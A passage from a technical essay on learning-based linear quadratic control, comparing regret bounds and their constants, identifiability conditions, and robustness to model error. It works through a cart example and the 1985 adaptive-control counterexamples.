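The norm of P(s) therefore cannot grow faster than the solution of the scalar equation z′ = 4εz³ that starts at ‖P‖, which is

z(s) = ‖P‖ / √(1 − 8ε‖P‖²s).

This stays finite up to s = 1 if 8ε‖P‖² < 1. Then every system on the line, including the estimated one, is stabilisable, and P and the optimal gain change by a limited amount. The argument does not use controllability. If ε is at most 1/(54‖P‖⁵), the excess cost of the certainty-equivalent gain is at most 142‖P‖⁸ times the squared estimation error. Another version of the theorem has a condition that the learner can check from the estimates and a bound on their error, without knowing the true P.

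For the scalar system, P is about 1.95. The first condition allows errors up to 0.033, and the second allows errors up to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. The second limit is 11 times looser than the one in Hazan and colleagues' proof, so it requires about 130 times less data. It is still conservative, because with errors of that size the bound allows an extra cost of 0.013 per step, while the worst combination of errors adds about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

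The comparison is less clear for the cart, where ‖P‖ is 29.5 and the second condition requires errors below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The threshold in Hazan and colleagues' condition is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ with force in tens of newtons and about 10⁻²⁰ with force in newtons. Simchowitz and Foster require R to be the identity, which fixes the force unit, so the choice of units can neither improve nor worsen their bound.

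### Why √T is the limit for an unknown system

The resulting regret bound is of order √T, and a lower bound of the same order shows that no learner can improve the rate when A and B are both unknown. Earlier, Dean and colleagues had given an efficient algorithm with regret of order T^(2/3), and Faradonbeh and colleagues had conjectured that a learner might achieve log T.

A rough calculation gives the √T rate. Under a fixed gain K, the noise alone is enough to estimate A+BK with squared error that falls like 1/t, so the resulting regret adds up to only about log T. Telling apart pairs (A, B) with the same A+BK requires added random inputs. Inputs of variance s² add about Ts² to the regret over T steps. They reduce the remaining squared error in A and B to about 1/(Ts²), and that error adds about 1/s² to the regret over the same period. The total, Ts² + 1/s², is smallest at s² = 1/√T, where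 it is about 2√T.

The upper and lower bounds both grow as √T, but their constants are very different. The upper bound contains ‖P‖^5.5 and the lower bound contains ‖P‖⁻². For the cart, the two differ by a factor of about 10¹¹, so the √T rate gives almost no information about the size of the regret.

### What prior knowledge buys

If the learner knows B, any error in A changes the closed loop, so the learner can detect it without random inputs. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, prove that the expected regret is then of order (log T)². They prove the same if the learner knows A and the optimal gain K has full row rank. An error Δ in B changes the closed loop by ΔK, and full row rank ensures that ΔK is nonzero whenever Δ is.

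When the optimal gain is close to zero, the regret rate returns to √T, even for a system with one state, one input and known A. The optimal inputs are then too small to reveal the sign of B.

Both results assume that the learner knows T, a stabilising gain, and bounds on that gain's cost, the optimal cost and the norms of A and B. Cassel and colleagues bound the average regret over all runs, so they cannot ignore rare runs in which a bad estimate makes the state grow very large. Their learner permanently returns to the given gain if the state or the computed gain becomes too large.

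Jedra and Proutiere (2021), in *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control*, reduce (log T)² to log T and drop most of these inputs. Their learner needs a stabilising gain and the sub-Gaussian constant of the noise, but no norm bounds and no horizon. It can update its gain at every step. It switches to the given stabilising gain when the sum of all past squared states exceeds a threshold, and switches back once a second, lower threshold overtakes the sum. Both thresholds grow faster than t. They show that the expected number of steps spent on this fallback is finite.

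The bound for known B has a better rate but not a better constant. It contains ‖P‖^9.5, which is about 9 × 10¹³ for the cart. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would be 9 × 10¹³ σ² log T, which exceeds the total optimal cost for the first 8 × 10¹³ steps, or about 250,000 years.

### Learning only what the controller needs

Engineers more often know some entries of A and B than the whole of either matrix. *Controller Identifiability* gives a condition for this case, treating A and B as known functions of a few unknown parameters. It calls a change in the parameters invisible if it leaves the closed loop under the optimal gain unchanged. Controller identifiability holds if every invisible change also leaves the optimal gain unchanged, at least to first order.

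The paper then sorts problems by the best worst-case regret that any learner can achieve on systems near a known nominal one:

- If no parameter affects the optimal gain to first order, the regret stays bounded.
- If some parameter does and controller identifiability holds, the regret is of order log T.
- If controller identifiability fails, it is of order √T.

"Near" means within a distance proportional to T^(−1/4). At that distance, the nominal gain's loss per step is proportional to T^(−1/2), so a learner that keeps the nominal gain has regret of order √T. This leaves open whether learning from data and changing the gain can reduce this regret.

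If A is invertible, as it is for the cart, the condition is simply that the optimal closed loop must determine every unknown. Suppose the velocity row of the cart's A is (−s, 1−f), where s is an unknown spring term and f is unknown friction, and the motor entry is b. With the optimal gain (k₁, k₂), the velocity row of the closed loop is (−s + bk₁, 1 − f + bk₂). If the engineer knows that there is no spring, the first entry determines b and the second then determines f. If s is also unknown, two measured numbers can't determine three unknowns. A stronger motor with a different spring and friction can then give the same closed loop, which is how the two carts could look alike.

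| Unknown about the cart | Cost of force | Do the data under the optimal gain settle the gain? | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength | R = 1 | Yes | log T |
| Motor strength and friction | R = 1 | Yes | log T |
| Motor strength, friction and spring | R = 1 | No | √T |
| Motor strength, friction and spring | R = 0 | Yes | at most (log T)² |

The last row comes from *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026), which allows the cost to ignore some or all of the inputs. If the cost ignores force, it depends only on the closed loop. The cart with the stronger motor and the different spring and friction can produce exactly the same set of closed loops as the original cart. Both carts therefore have the same best closed loop, and the same gain achieves it, so the learner does not need to tell them apart. In general, when the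 cost ignores all the inputs, the learner only needs to know which directions of the state the inputs can push, not how strongly. For the cart, that means knowing that force changes the velocity. Without a cost on force, the optimal controller is much more aggressive, with a gain of about (−9.5, −11).

Vignola and colleagues prove expected regret of order (log T)² whenever controller identifiability holds for the true system, without a known nominal model. Their learner explores for a number of steps proportional to log T, then acts on its current estimates without adding noise. A fixed chance of failure would contribute regret proportional to T, so exploration must last long enough to bring the probability of failure below 1/T². The learner must be given a stabilising gain, the horizon, the variance of the Gaussian noise, bounds on the norms of A and B and on two costs, and lower bounds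 on two further quantities. One of these quantities measures how strongly the optimal closed loop reacts to the visible unknowns, and it is hard to see how a user could know it before learning the system.

That last quantity can also be arbitrarily small. Vignola and colleagues describe a family of two-state systems with one unknown number θ, where controller identifiability fails only at θ = 0. The constant in front of (log T)² grows without limit as θ approaches 0. Over the whole family, the worst-case regret of any learner is at least

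(3.6 × 10⁻⁴/(1+R)) √T − 2.4,

and this remains true if θ = 0 is left out. A system can therefore satisfy the condition and still behave, over any realistic horizon, like one that fails it. Lower bounds can be loose as well. With R = 0, this one is negative until T reaches about 44 million, which is 51 days at ten steps per second.

Vignola and colleagues' experiment balances a half-metre pole on a one-kilogram cart, with no penalty on the force. The ratio of the two nonzero entries of B depends only on the pole's length, which anyone can measure. One learner knows this ratio and estimates only the overall strength, while the other estimates the two entries separately. Over 700,000 steps, or nearly ten hours of simulated time, the first learner's regret is consistent with the (log T)² bound, and the second's grows visibly faster. Vignola and colleagues set the exploration phase to 2,000 steps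 by hand because the theory's constants are conservative, and they chose the emergency thresholds by rule of thumb. The experiment therefore supports the condition but does not test the algorithm with the theorem's constants.

### An exploration bonus and its assumption

Random inputs explore every direction equally, including those the learner has already estimated well. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* directs exploration by changing the cost. The learner keeps the matrix V of past states and inputs, and subtracts a multiple of V⁻¹, capped at a maximum size, from the cost matrices. This lowers the cost of directions with little data, so the optimal gain for the modified cost steers the system toward them. Each update requires solving one Riccati equation, and in the paper's tests it was about ten times faster than the updates of two earlier optimistic methods.

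The regret is of order √T with high probability. The central assumption is that the true matrices lie within a distance 1/λ of an initial estimate, and that every model in that ball is stabilisable. The paper notes that this is not restrictive in itself, since the ball can be as large as necessary. But the proof also requires λ to be large enough that one set of gains stabilises every model in the ball and the modified cost stays positive. The proof shows that such a λ exists but does not give its value.

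The second requirement is that the cap on the bonus be below 1. With the cart's optimal closed loop, the cap is about 770/λ, so the initial estimate must be within about 0.0013 of the truth, even before allowing for the other models in the ball. This margin is 1.3% of the motor entry, while the gain (−1, −1.5) tolerates a motor nearly 14 times as strong as expected.

Unlike earlier optimistic methods, this one does not need a more accurate initial estimate for a longer horizon. According to the paper's comparison, the method of Cohen, Koren and Mansour needs an initial error of order 1/√T, and another needs one of order 1/log T. In simulations of an aircraft's pitch and of a drone, the new method had the lowest median regret of five tuned algorithms. The runs lasted 200 steps, which is too short to show how fast regret grows, and the median would not reveal a few runs with very high regret.

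### How large the regret really is

Bounds cannot settle how loose they are, but an exact calculation can. Wang and Janson (2021), in *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control*, work out the limit of the regret itself for a certainty-equivalent learner that updates its gain at every step. It adds noise of variance τ²(log t)^a/√t to its inputs, where a is a constant above 3/2. As T grows, the ratio of its regret to

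2τ² tr(BᵀPB + R) √T (log T)^a

tends to 1. For the cart, the trace is 1.19, so the regret is about 2.4τ²√T (log T)^a. No power of ‖P‖ appears beyond the first.

The formula gives lower regret when τ² is smaller, meaning less exploration. Wang and Janson explain that the cost of the random inputs dominates in the long run, and the cost of acting on imperfect estimates is smaller by logarithmic factors. Lower regret still comes with less accurate estimates, because the regret multiplied by the variance of each estimated entry of B tends to σ² tr(BᵀPB + R). If the cart's noise has standard deviation 0.01 and the motor's strength must be estimated to within 1%, this limit puts the regret at about 119. The optimal controller takes 53 minutes to accumulate that much cost.

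Wang and Janson tested their formula with 1,000 simulations each of a stable and an unstable system. The formula described the average regret well, even early in the runs, although individual runs varied widely. The 95% confidence regions contained the true matrices close to 95% of the time.

For the cart, it is possible to add the cost of estimation errors to the cost of the random inputs and drop the logarithms. The result is a leading-order estimate, and no theorem covers it:

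regret ≈ (2.4τ² + 4,200σ⁴/τ²) √T.

The best choice is τ² ≈ 42σ², which gives about 200σ²√T. In Simchowitz and Foster's upper bound, the factor in place of 200 is ‖P‖^5.5, about 1.2 × 10⁸, before numerical constants and logarithms.

The learner starts with the hand-picked stabilising gain (−1, −1.5), which loses 0.61σ² per step. Learning is worthwhile only if its regret is less than the loss from keeping that gain. The learner breaks even after about 110,000 steps (three hours) under the leading-order estimate, and after about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps (120 million years) under the upper bound.

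The three hours do not account for the start of the run, which asymptotic formulas cannot describe. Wang and Janson's limit does not depend on the starting gain, but the starting gain strongly affected regret in their simulations of the unstable system. They tried two starting gains whose closed loops both had spectral radius 0.5. Regret was much higher when the closed loop had entries of 4 below the diagonal than when it had entries of 0.5. When they removed the rule that returns to the starting gain after a large state, a few runs on the stable system had such large early regret that the average rose above the 95th percentile.

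## Testing the assumptions against a real machine

The estimate that a learner breaks even on the cart after three hours assumes that the cart follows x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t) exactly. No real cart does, because of effects such as friction, a slow motor or a dragging cable. Any such effect that A and B leave out becomes part of w, and the theorems require w to meet certain conditions. An engineer can check most of these conditions from a log of the machine running under a gain that already stabilises it.

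### What to log and what to compute

At every step, the log should include the state, the commanded input and the input the actuator delivered. Sampling has to be fast enough to show vibrations, because a 10 Hz vibration looks like a constant offset when sampled every 0.1 seconds. For this reason, *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* sets the sampling interval from a known bound on the continuous-time matrix. For the cart under K = (−1, −1.5), that matrix has norm 2, and the rule gives one sample every 0.033 seconds, three times the controller's rate.

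One run should be ordinary operation with small random inputs added, because data from feedback alone determine only A+BK, not A and B separately. Another should include motions as large as the machine will ever make, because effects such as air drag may be too small to detect in ordinary operation. If the noise has standard deviation 0.01, the cart's velocity under K has a standard deviation of about 0.027 metres per second. Air drag that removes 0.01v² from the velocity v at each step changes the velocity by less than 0.00001 metres per second at that speed, but by 0.04 at two metres per second.

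The engineer then compares each new state with a prediction made before it arrived, because a model can fit past data perfectly and still predict badly. Li (2026) gives an example in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*. The system's next output equals its input u whenever the current output y is 1/4 or more. The learner's model allows for an extra reaction of −2y when y is close to some unknown point θ. At every step the learner places θ at the current output and applies 2y to cancel a reaction that isn't there, so the output doubles. No earlier output lies near the current one, so the model fits all the past data perfectly, even though its one-step predictions are wrong every time and the output goes to infinity.

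| Assumption | What to compute | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The noise does not depend on the state | Prediction error against the length of the state | Errors lengthen as the state grows |
| The state is complete | Correlation of each error with earlier errors and earlier random inputs | Correlations well above 0.03 in 10,000 steps |
| The actuator obeys | Delivered minus commanded input | Flat stretches at a limit, or a constant delay |
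| A and B are fixed | Separate estimates from separate hours | Estimates differ by more than their error bounds |
| The system is controllable | The distance from uncontrollability, from the estimates | The distance is smaller than the estimation error |
| The noise is at most W | The largest error in each run | New records keep appearing late in the log |

The figure of 0.03 is three standard deviations for errors that are independent from step to step, so an occasional value slightly above it means little. A clear correlation between the errors and an input from several steps earlier usually means that the model is missing a delay or a hidden state.

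### Model error that grows with the state

The running example contains a model error. B = (0, 0.1) means that a force affects the position only one step later, but a force of u newtons held for 0.1 seconds moves a one-kilogram cart 0.005u metres within the step. Under K this displacement can be as large as 0.009 times the length of the state vector, so no fixed W bounds it at every state.

Suppose instead that the leftover at each step has length at most W + η‖x(t)‖, and that the cart starts at the origin. If D is the largest state length in the run, every disturbance is at most W + ηD. The state bound then gives D ≤ κ(W + ηD)/γ, and solving for D gives

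D ≤ κW/(γ − κη).

This argument gives a bound only if η is below γ/κ, which is about 0.027 for the cart. The error in B puts η at a third of that limit, which raises the bound from 36W to 54W. At η = 0.02 the bound is 134W. At 0.027 the argument gives no bound, however small W is.

The test is roughly right for the worst kind of error, since an error in A of norm 0.05 can give the cart's closed loop an eigenvalue of exactly 1. But it is much too strict for errors that make the loop more stable. Friction that removes 5% of the velocity at every step has η = 0.05 and fails the test, yet it lowers the spectral radius from 0.93 to 0.90.

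In practice, the engineer gets η and W from one plot of the prediction errors against the length of the state, ‖x‖. The engineer chooses a line W + η‖x‖ that lies above all the points, preferably the one that minimizes κW/(γ − κη). For errors linear in the state, 10,000 ordinary steps are enough, because they give each entry of the cart's closed-loop matrix with a standard error of about 0.004.

Drag is not linear, so its η depends on speed. Below two metres per second, the drag above is at most 0.02 times the velocity. The bound of 134W then applies as long as the norm of the state stays below 2, which the bound itself ensures if W is below 0.0149. This argument is sound but local, because one gust larger than W can take the cart out of the region where the argument holds.

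Hindsight regret also evaluates the benchmark gain on the same noise as the learner. This is a problem if w contains drag, because a gain that moved the cart more slowly would have produced less drag. The regret inequality can still be true, but the benchmark is no longer a controller that anyone could have run.

### How much error a learner can tolerate

The calculation so far assumes a fixed gain. A learning controller is more vulnerable to model error, because the error also distorts its estimates. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Chen, Ghai and colleagues, 2021) studies a system with a linear part, an ordinary disturbance f and a model error that may depend on the whole history of the state. The paper requires only that, up to any time, the square root of the summed squared model errors is at most h times the square root of the summed squared states. The constant h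 measures how much model error the controller tolerates.

The classical tool is the small-gain theorem. The ℓ2-gain G of a closed loop is the largest possible ratio of the root of the summed squared states to the root of the summed squared disturbances, and the loop tolerates any error with h below 1/G. For the cart under K, G is about 20.4, so h can be as large as 0.049. For a learner, the theorem guarantees very little tolerance, since the lower bound of Chen and Hazan implies that G grows exponentially with the number of states d.

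Chen and colleagues get around this by analysing the error directly. Like Chen and Hazan's learner, theirs uses probes large enough to make the effect of ordinary noise negligible. It then applies the gain that cancels the estimated A. But model error grows with the state, and so with the probe. After a probe of size ξ, the next state may differ from the model's prediction by about hξ. Dividing by ξ leaves an error of order h in each column of A, whatever the size of the probe. The lemma bounds this error by 3h per column, or 3h√d in norm over all d columns. If h ≤ 1/(12√d), the total is at most a quarter, which leaves room for the other estimation errors while keeping the norm of the closed loop below one half.

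So a learner with two states can tolerate h = 0.059, whatever the size of A. But the theorem requires as many inputs as states and a known lower bound on the strength of B, so it doesn't cover the cart. The gain is also still exponential in d. For d = 2, with matrices of norm at most 1.05 and B close to the identity, the proof bounds the state only by about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ times the learner's disturbance budget. Chen and colleagues credit Cusumano and Poolla (1988) with an algorithm that also handles fewer inputs than states, but it can take exponential time and its gain bound is doubly exponential. Chen and colleagues' main open problem is finding an efficient method for that case.

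They also state that a (k, κc)-strongly controllable system cannot, in general, tolerate a model error larger than 1/√κc. Their proof is a single example, a two-state system in which the second state drives the first with strength ε. A model error of size ε cancels that link, and no input can then reach the first state. The statement cannot hold for every system and every k, because for the cart with k = 2, 1/√κc is 0.007 and the hand-picked gain tolerates seven times as much. The idea behind the example still applies to the cart. An error of 0.1 would cancel the effect of the cart's velocity on its position, so no controller can tolerate h = 0.1, and the hand-picked gain is within about a factor of two of the best possible.

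Allowing for a wider range of systems raises the minimum gain a learner can achieve, even without model error. For x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + f(t), Chen and colleagues prove that a learner with a finite gain for every a between −M and M has a gain of at least M/8 at each of those values. A learner that allows for |a| up to 20 therefore has a gain of at least 2.5, even if a is 0.

### Regret when the model class is wrong

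A small model error that leaves the machine stable can still ruin a regret guarantee. In *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024) study a linear plant whose matrices are a weighted sum of a few basis matrices. The learner estimates only the weights, which takes far less data than estimating every entry, but its basis comes from earlier data on related machines and is slightly wrong. The error is measured by D_Φ, the distance between the true and assumed bases, which is 0 if they span the same set of matrices.

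If the noise alone excites all the unknown weights, the expected regret is at most of order

log²T + D_Φ² T,

and if the learner has to add random inputs, it is at most of order √T log T + √D_Φ · T. The second term appears because the best model in the wrong class stays wrong, so the learner pays a little extra at every step for ever. In the second case the learner also keeps the variance of its random inputs above a floor proportional to √D_Φ, instead of letting it fade.

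This makes a slightly wrong model good for short runs and bad for long ones. If learning from scratch has regret of about √T, and the bounds are tight, the wrong basis has lower regret up to a horizon proportional to 1/D_Φ⁴ in the first case and 1/D_Φ in the second. Halving the error makes that horizon 16 times longer in the first case but only twice as long in the second.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a linearised cart with a pole, where 5 weights replace 20 matrix entries. With a basis error of 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2, regret started well below that of a learner with no prior knowledge but later exceeded it. A basis fitted to 1,200 steps from each of five related carts had an error of about 0.2 and gave the same pattern. The theorems require much smaller errors and longer first phases than the simulations used. Lee and colleagues call these requirements "quite stringent" and say the predicted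 trends hold anyway. They suggest that a learner could also estimate A and B from scratch and switch to that estimate once it is better than the basis, but leave the analysis to future work.

For nonlinear models, Li proves a similar result without probing. The learner fits a model with d parameters from a known bounded set, such as a neural network of fixed size, and picks the input that should bring the next output to its target. The average squared output and input stay bounded if the part of the real system outside the model is at most δ(1 + the size of recent outputs and inputs) and δ is below some threshold. The average squared tracking error then settles within a constant times δ^(4/(d+2)) of the best possible. This bound is proportional to δ when d = 2, but when d = 10, making δ a thousand times smaller reduces it only tenfold. A larger network lowers δ but can also lower the threshold,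 and Li leaves the size of that trade-off open, so an engineer can't yet compute whether a given network is accurate enough.

### Limits on the input

Controllability assumes that the controller can apply any input it likes. Take the scalar system

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ W.

The system is controllable in one step with κc = 1. But from a state x above zero, the strongest braking input gives a next state of 1.2x − 1 + w, and with w = W this is larger than x when x exceeds 5(1 − W). From there the noise can push the state outwards forever, and no controller can guarantee that it returns. Beyond 5(1 + W), the state will not return even if the noise pushes it inwards at every step.

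The noise must also be small enough for the controller to keep the state bounded. From x = 0, a single disturbance can move the state to W, which must be at most 5(1−W). W can therefore be at most 5/6, but the theorems for arbitrary noise allow any finite W.

Gaussian noise has no such limit, so every controller eventually fails, because each step has a small chance of a disturbance large enough to push the state beyond recovery. How long this takes depends strongly on the standard deviation σ. For a controller that cancels the state whenever it can, a rough calculation based on the most likely escape route gives exp(3.8/σ²) steps. That is about 45 steps for σ = 1, a few million (several days) for σ = 0.5, and billions of years for σ = 0.3. The average-cost theorem is false for all three machines, but this matters in practice only for the first two.

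Checking for saturation means calculating both the feedback input and the exploration input added to it. Under a fixed gain, the feedback input is at most ‖K‖κW/γ, which is about 66W for the cart, so feedback alone never saturates a 5-newton motor if W is below 0.076. The random ±1 inputs that Hazan and colleagues add for exploration would use the scalar system's whole input range even without feedback. Chen and Hazan's first input is larger than any motor could deliver.

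The second calculation concerns κc. A 5-newton motor needs about nine steps to move the cart one metre and stop it. A κc computed for k = 2 assumes a 100-newton motor, so it doesn't apply to this cart.

*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that such constraints, like unmodelled dynamics, lead to guarantees that hold only in part of the state space. The scalar system shows why a global guarantee is impossible there.

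### The 1985 counterexamples

A well-known warning about unmodelled dynamics predates regret theory. By 1980 several adaptive controllers had proofs of stability. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated these controllers on plants that violate the proofs' assumption that the designer knows how many more poles than zeros the plant has (roughly, how slowly its output starts to follow the input).

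Their plant was a simple lag with a time constant of one second, followed by dynamics about 15 times faster, which the controller's model left out. The input was u = k_y y + k_r r, where y is the output and r is a reference signal. The controller continuously adjusted both gains to make the output follow an ideal response to r. The starting gains were k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, which stabilise the plant with the fast dynamics included.

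| Reference r(t) | Disturbance on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | Stable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable after a slow drift |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | Unstable after a slow drift |

At 16.1 radians per second the plant responds exactly half a cycle late, so a correction meant to reduce the error adds to it. The adjustment rule also amplifies that frequency more and more until the loop becomes unstable.

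The other mechanism is slower and worse for a user, because the output looks settled for minutes while it develops. The rule changes k_y in proportion to the measured output times the tracking error. A sinusoidal disturbance on the measurement appears in both factors, so their product contains its square, which has a positive average. This makes k_y drift towards stronger feedback for as long as the disturbance lasts. Stronger feedback is harmless on the one-second lag alone, but with the fast part included, the loop becomes unstable once k_y passes about −17. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance, so a machine with a tenth of the disturbance runs a hundred times longer. Rohrs and colleagues found the same behaviour in discrete-time algorithms, including the self-tuning regulator, an ancestor of the certainty-equivalent learners.

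Whether the cart stays stable under an unmodelled delay depends on the gain. Suppose its motor responds one step late. The gentle gain (−1, −1.5) still stabilises it, and would do so with a delay of up to six steps. The aggressive gain (−100, −20), which stops the modelled cart in two steps, makes the delayed cart's state grow by about 52% per step. A learner that relies on its model and penalises force only lightly will choose something like the second gain. Before running any learner, the engineer should therefore command a sudden force and measure how many steps pass before the cart reacts.

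### Replies from adaptive control

Researchers agreed that the assumptions mattered but disagreed about what followed from this. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) noted that the key condition of the older proofs can fail because of very small unmodelled time constants. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in an earlier version with the same title, had concluded that the algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. In the published version, they accepted the algorithms where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" can take over. The regret algorithms of Cassel, Jedra and Lee and their colleagues have such a safety net, because they return to the given gain when the state grows too large.

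In a reply printed at the end of the 1985 paper, Karl Åström, one of the inventors of the self-tuning regulator, traced the drift to poor excitation. A constant reference determines only one combination of k_y and k_r, so all the gain pairs along a line work equally well, and disturbances push the gains along it. (A learner that always plays u = Kx has the same problem.) He recommended monitoring the excitation and, when it is poor, adding perturbations or switching off the adaptation. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data" and noted that several practical adaptive systems already worked this way.

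Åström's slides *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* consider a simple discrete-time system, y(t+1) = θ₀y(t) + a + u(t), with a model that omits the constant a. If the controller cancels its estimate of θ₀y(t), the leftover a makes the learning algorithm raise its estimate of θ₀ a little at each step. Eventually the controller overcorrects so strongly that the output oscillates with growing swings. These swings give the algorithm enough information to lower the estimate, and then the slow drift starts again. A log from such a machine looks excellent apart from occasional violent bursts, so outliers are worth examining before they are deleted.

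Excitation does not fully solve the problem. Rohrs and colleagues reply that the inputs that destabilised their controllers count as exciting by the usual definition, and that the probing has to be at low frequencies and strong enough to outweigh the disturbance. This matters for learners that use random inputs whose variance shrinks like 1/√t, because the model error does not shrink with the inputs and eventually dominates the estimates. Lee and colleagues address this by keeping their random inputs above a minimum level.

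A second reply was to cap the gains. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) adapt only the feedback gain and cap it at 16.7, just below the limit of 17. They prove that everything then stays bounded for any bounded reference. On the first reference in the table, the capped gain took 1,377 seconds to drift to the edge of its allowed range and then stayed there. Without the cap, the simulation went unstable. With a constant reference of 10, however, the capped gain and the output stayed bounded but cycled indefinitely. The cap must also be high enough to control the slow part of the plant and low enough not to destabilise the fast part, so the designer still needs to know something about the unmodelled dynamics. The gain limits in Abbasi-Yadkori's admissible class could serve the same purpose in a regret algorithm,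 if the user chose them with the fast dynamics in mind.

### Drift and missing measurements

The theorems also assume fixed matrices. Suppose the cart's motor warms up and loses 10% of its strength per hour. With random forces of standard deviation 0.1 and noise of 0.01, an estimate from the last n steps has a relative standard error of 1/√n, and it reflects the motor's strength half a window ago. The error is smallest, about 1.5%, with a window of about 6,400 steps, or 11 minutes, and longer windows increase it. A learner that averages over its whole history falls steadily further behind, so its regret grows at least linearly with time. The cart remains stable long after the estimate becomes inaccurate, because the gentle gain tolerates a motor far weaker than expected.

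Many machines measure only part of their state. If the cart has only a position sensor with an error of 1 millimetre, a velocity computed from successive readings is off by about 0.014 metres per second, more than the noise of 0.01 in the example. These errors are correlated from one step to the next and appear in both the regressors and the outcomes, so least squares stays biased no matter how long the run is. An engineer should then use a theorem for measured outputs, such as that of Simchowitz, Singh and Hazan, instead of treating the estimated velocity as the true state.

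### What a trial on hardware would have to show

The experiments by Lale, Lee, Wang, Janson and their colleagues are linear simulations, so they satisfy the linear model by construction and test only the learner. An engineer can learn more about the assumptions from the 1985 simulations, whose designers deliberately included a part that was missing from the controller's model.

According to Lavretsky, Annaswamy and Gibson, an adaptive flight controller needs guaranteed performance under changes in gain and delay before it can be certified. An engineer can easily test a learner on a cart under the same changes, multiplying the commanded force by a factor or delaying it by a few steps to find where the learner fails.

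A successful trial is limited evidence that the assumptions hold. One good hour under a learned gain shows that the gain worked in that hour's conditions, but it shows little about W, since the worst gust may not have blown, or about drift, which can take a hundred times longer to show up on a quiet machine. Confirming the failure probability δ also takes many runs. To be 95% sure that fewer than one run in a hundred fails, an engineer needs about 300 runs in a row without a failure, each starting from scratch and lasting as long as the theorem's horizon.
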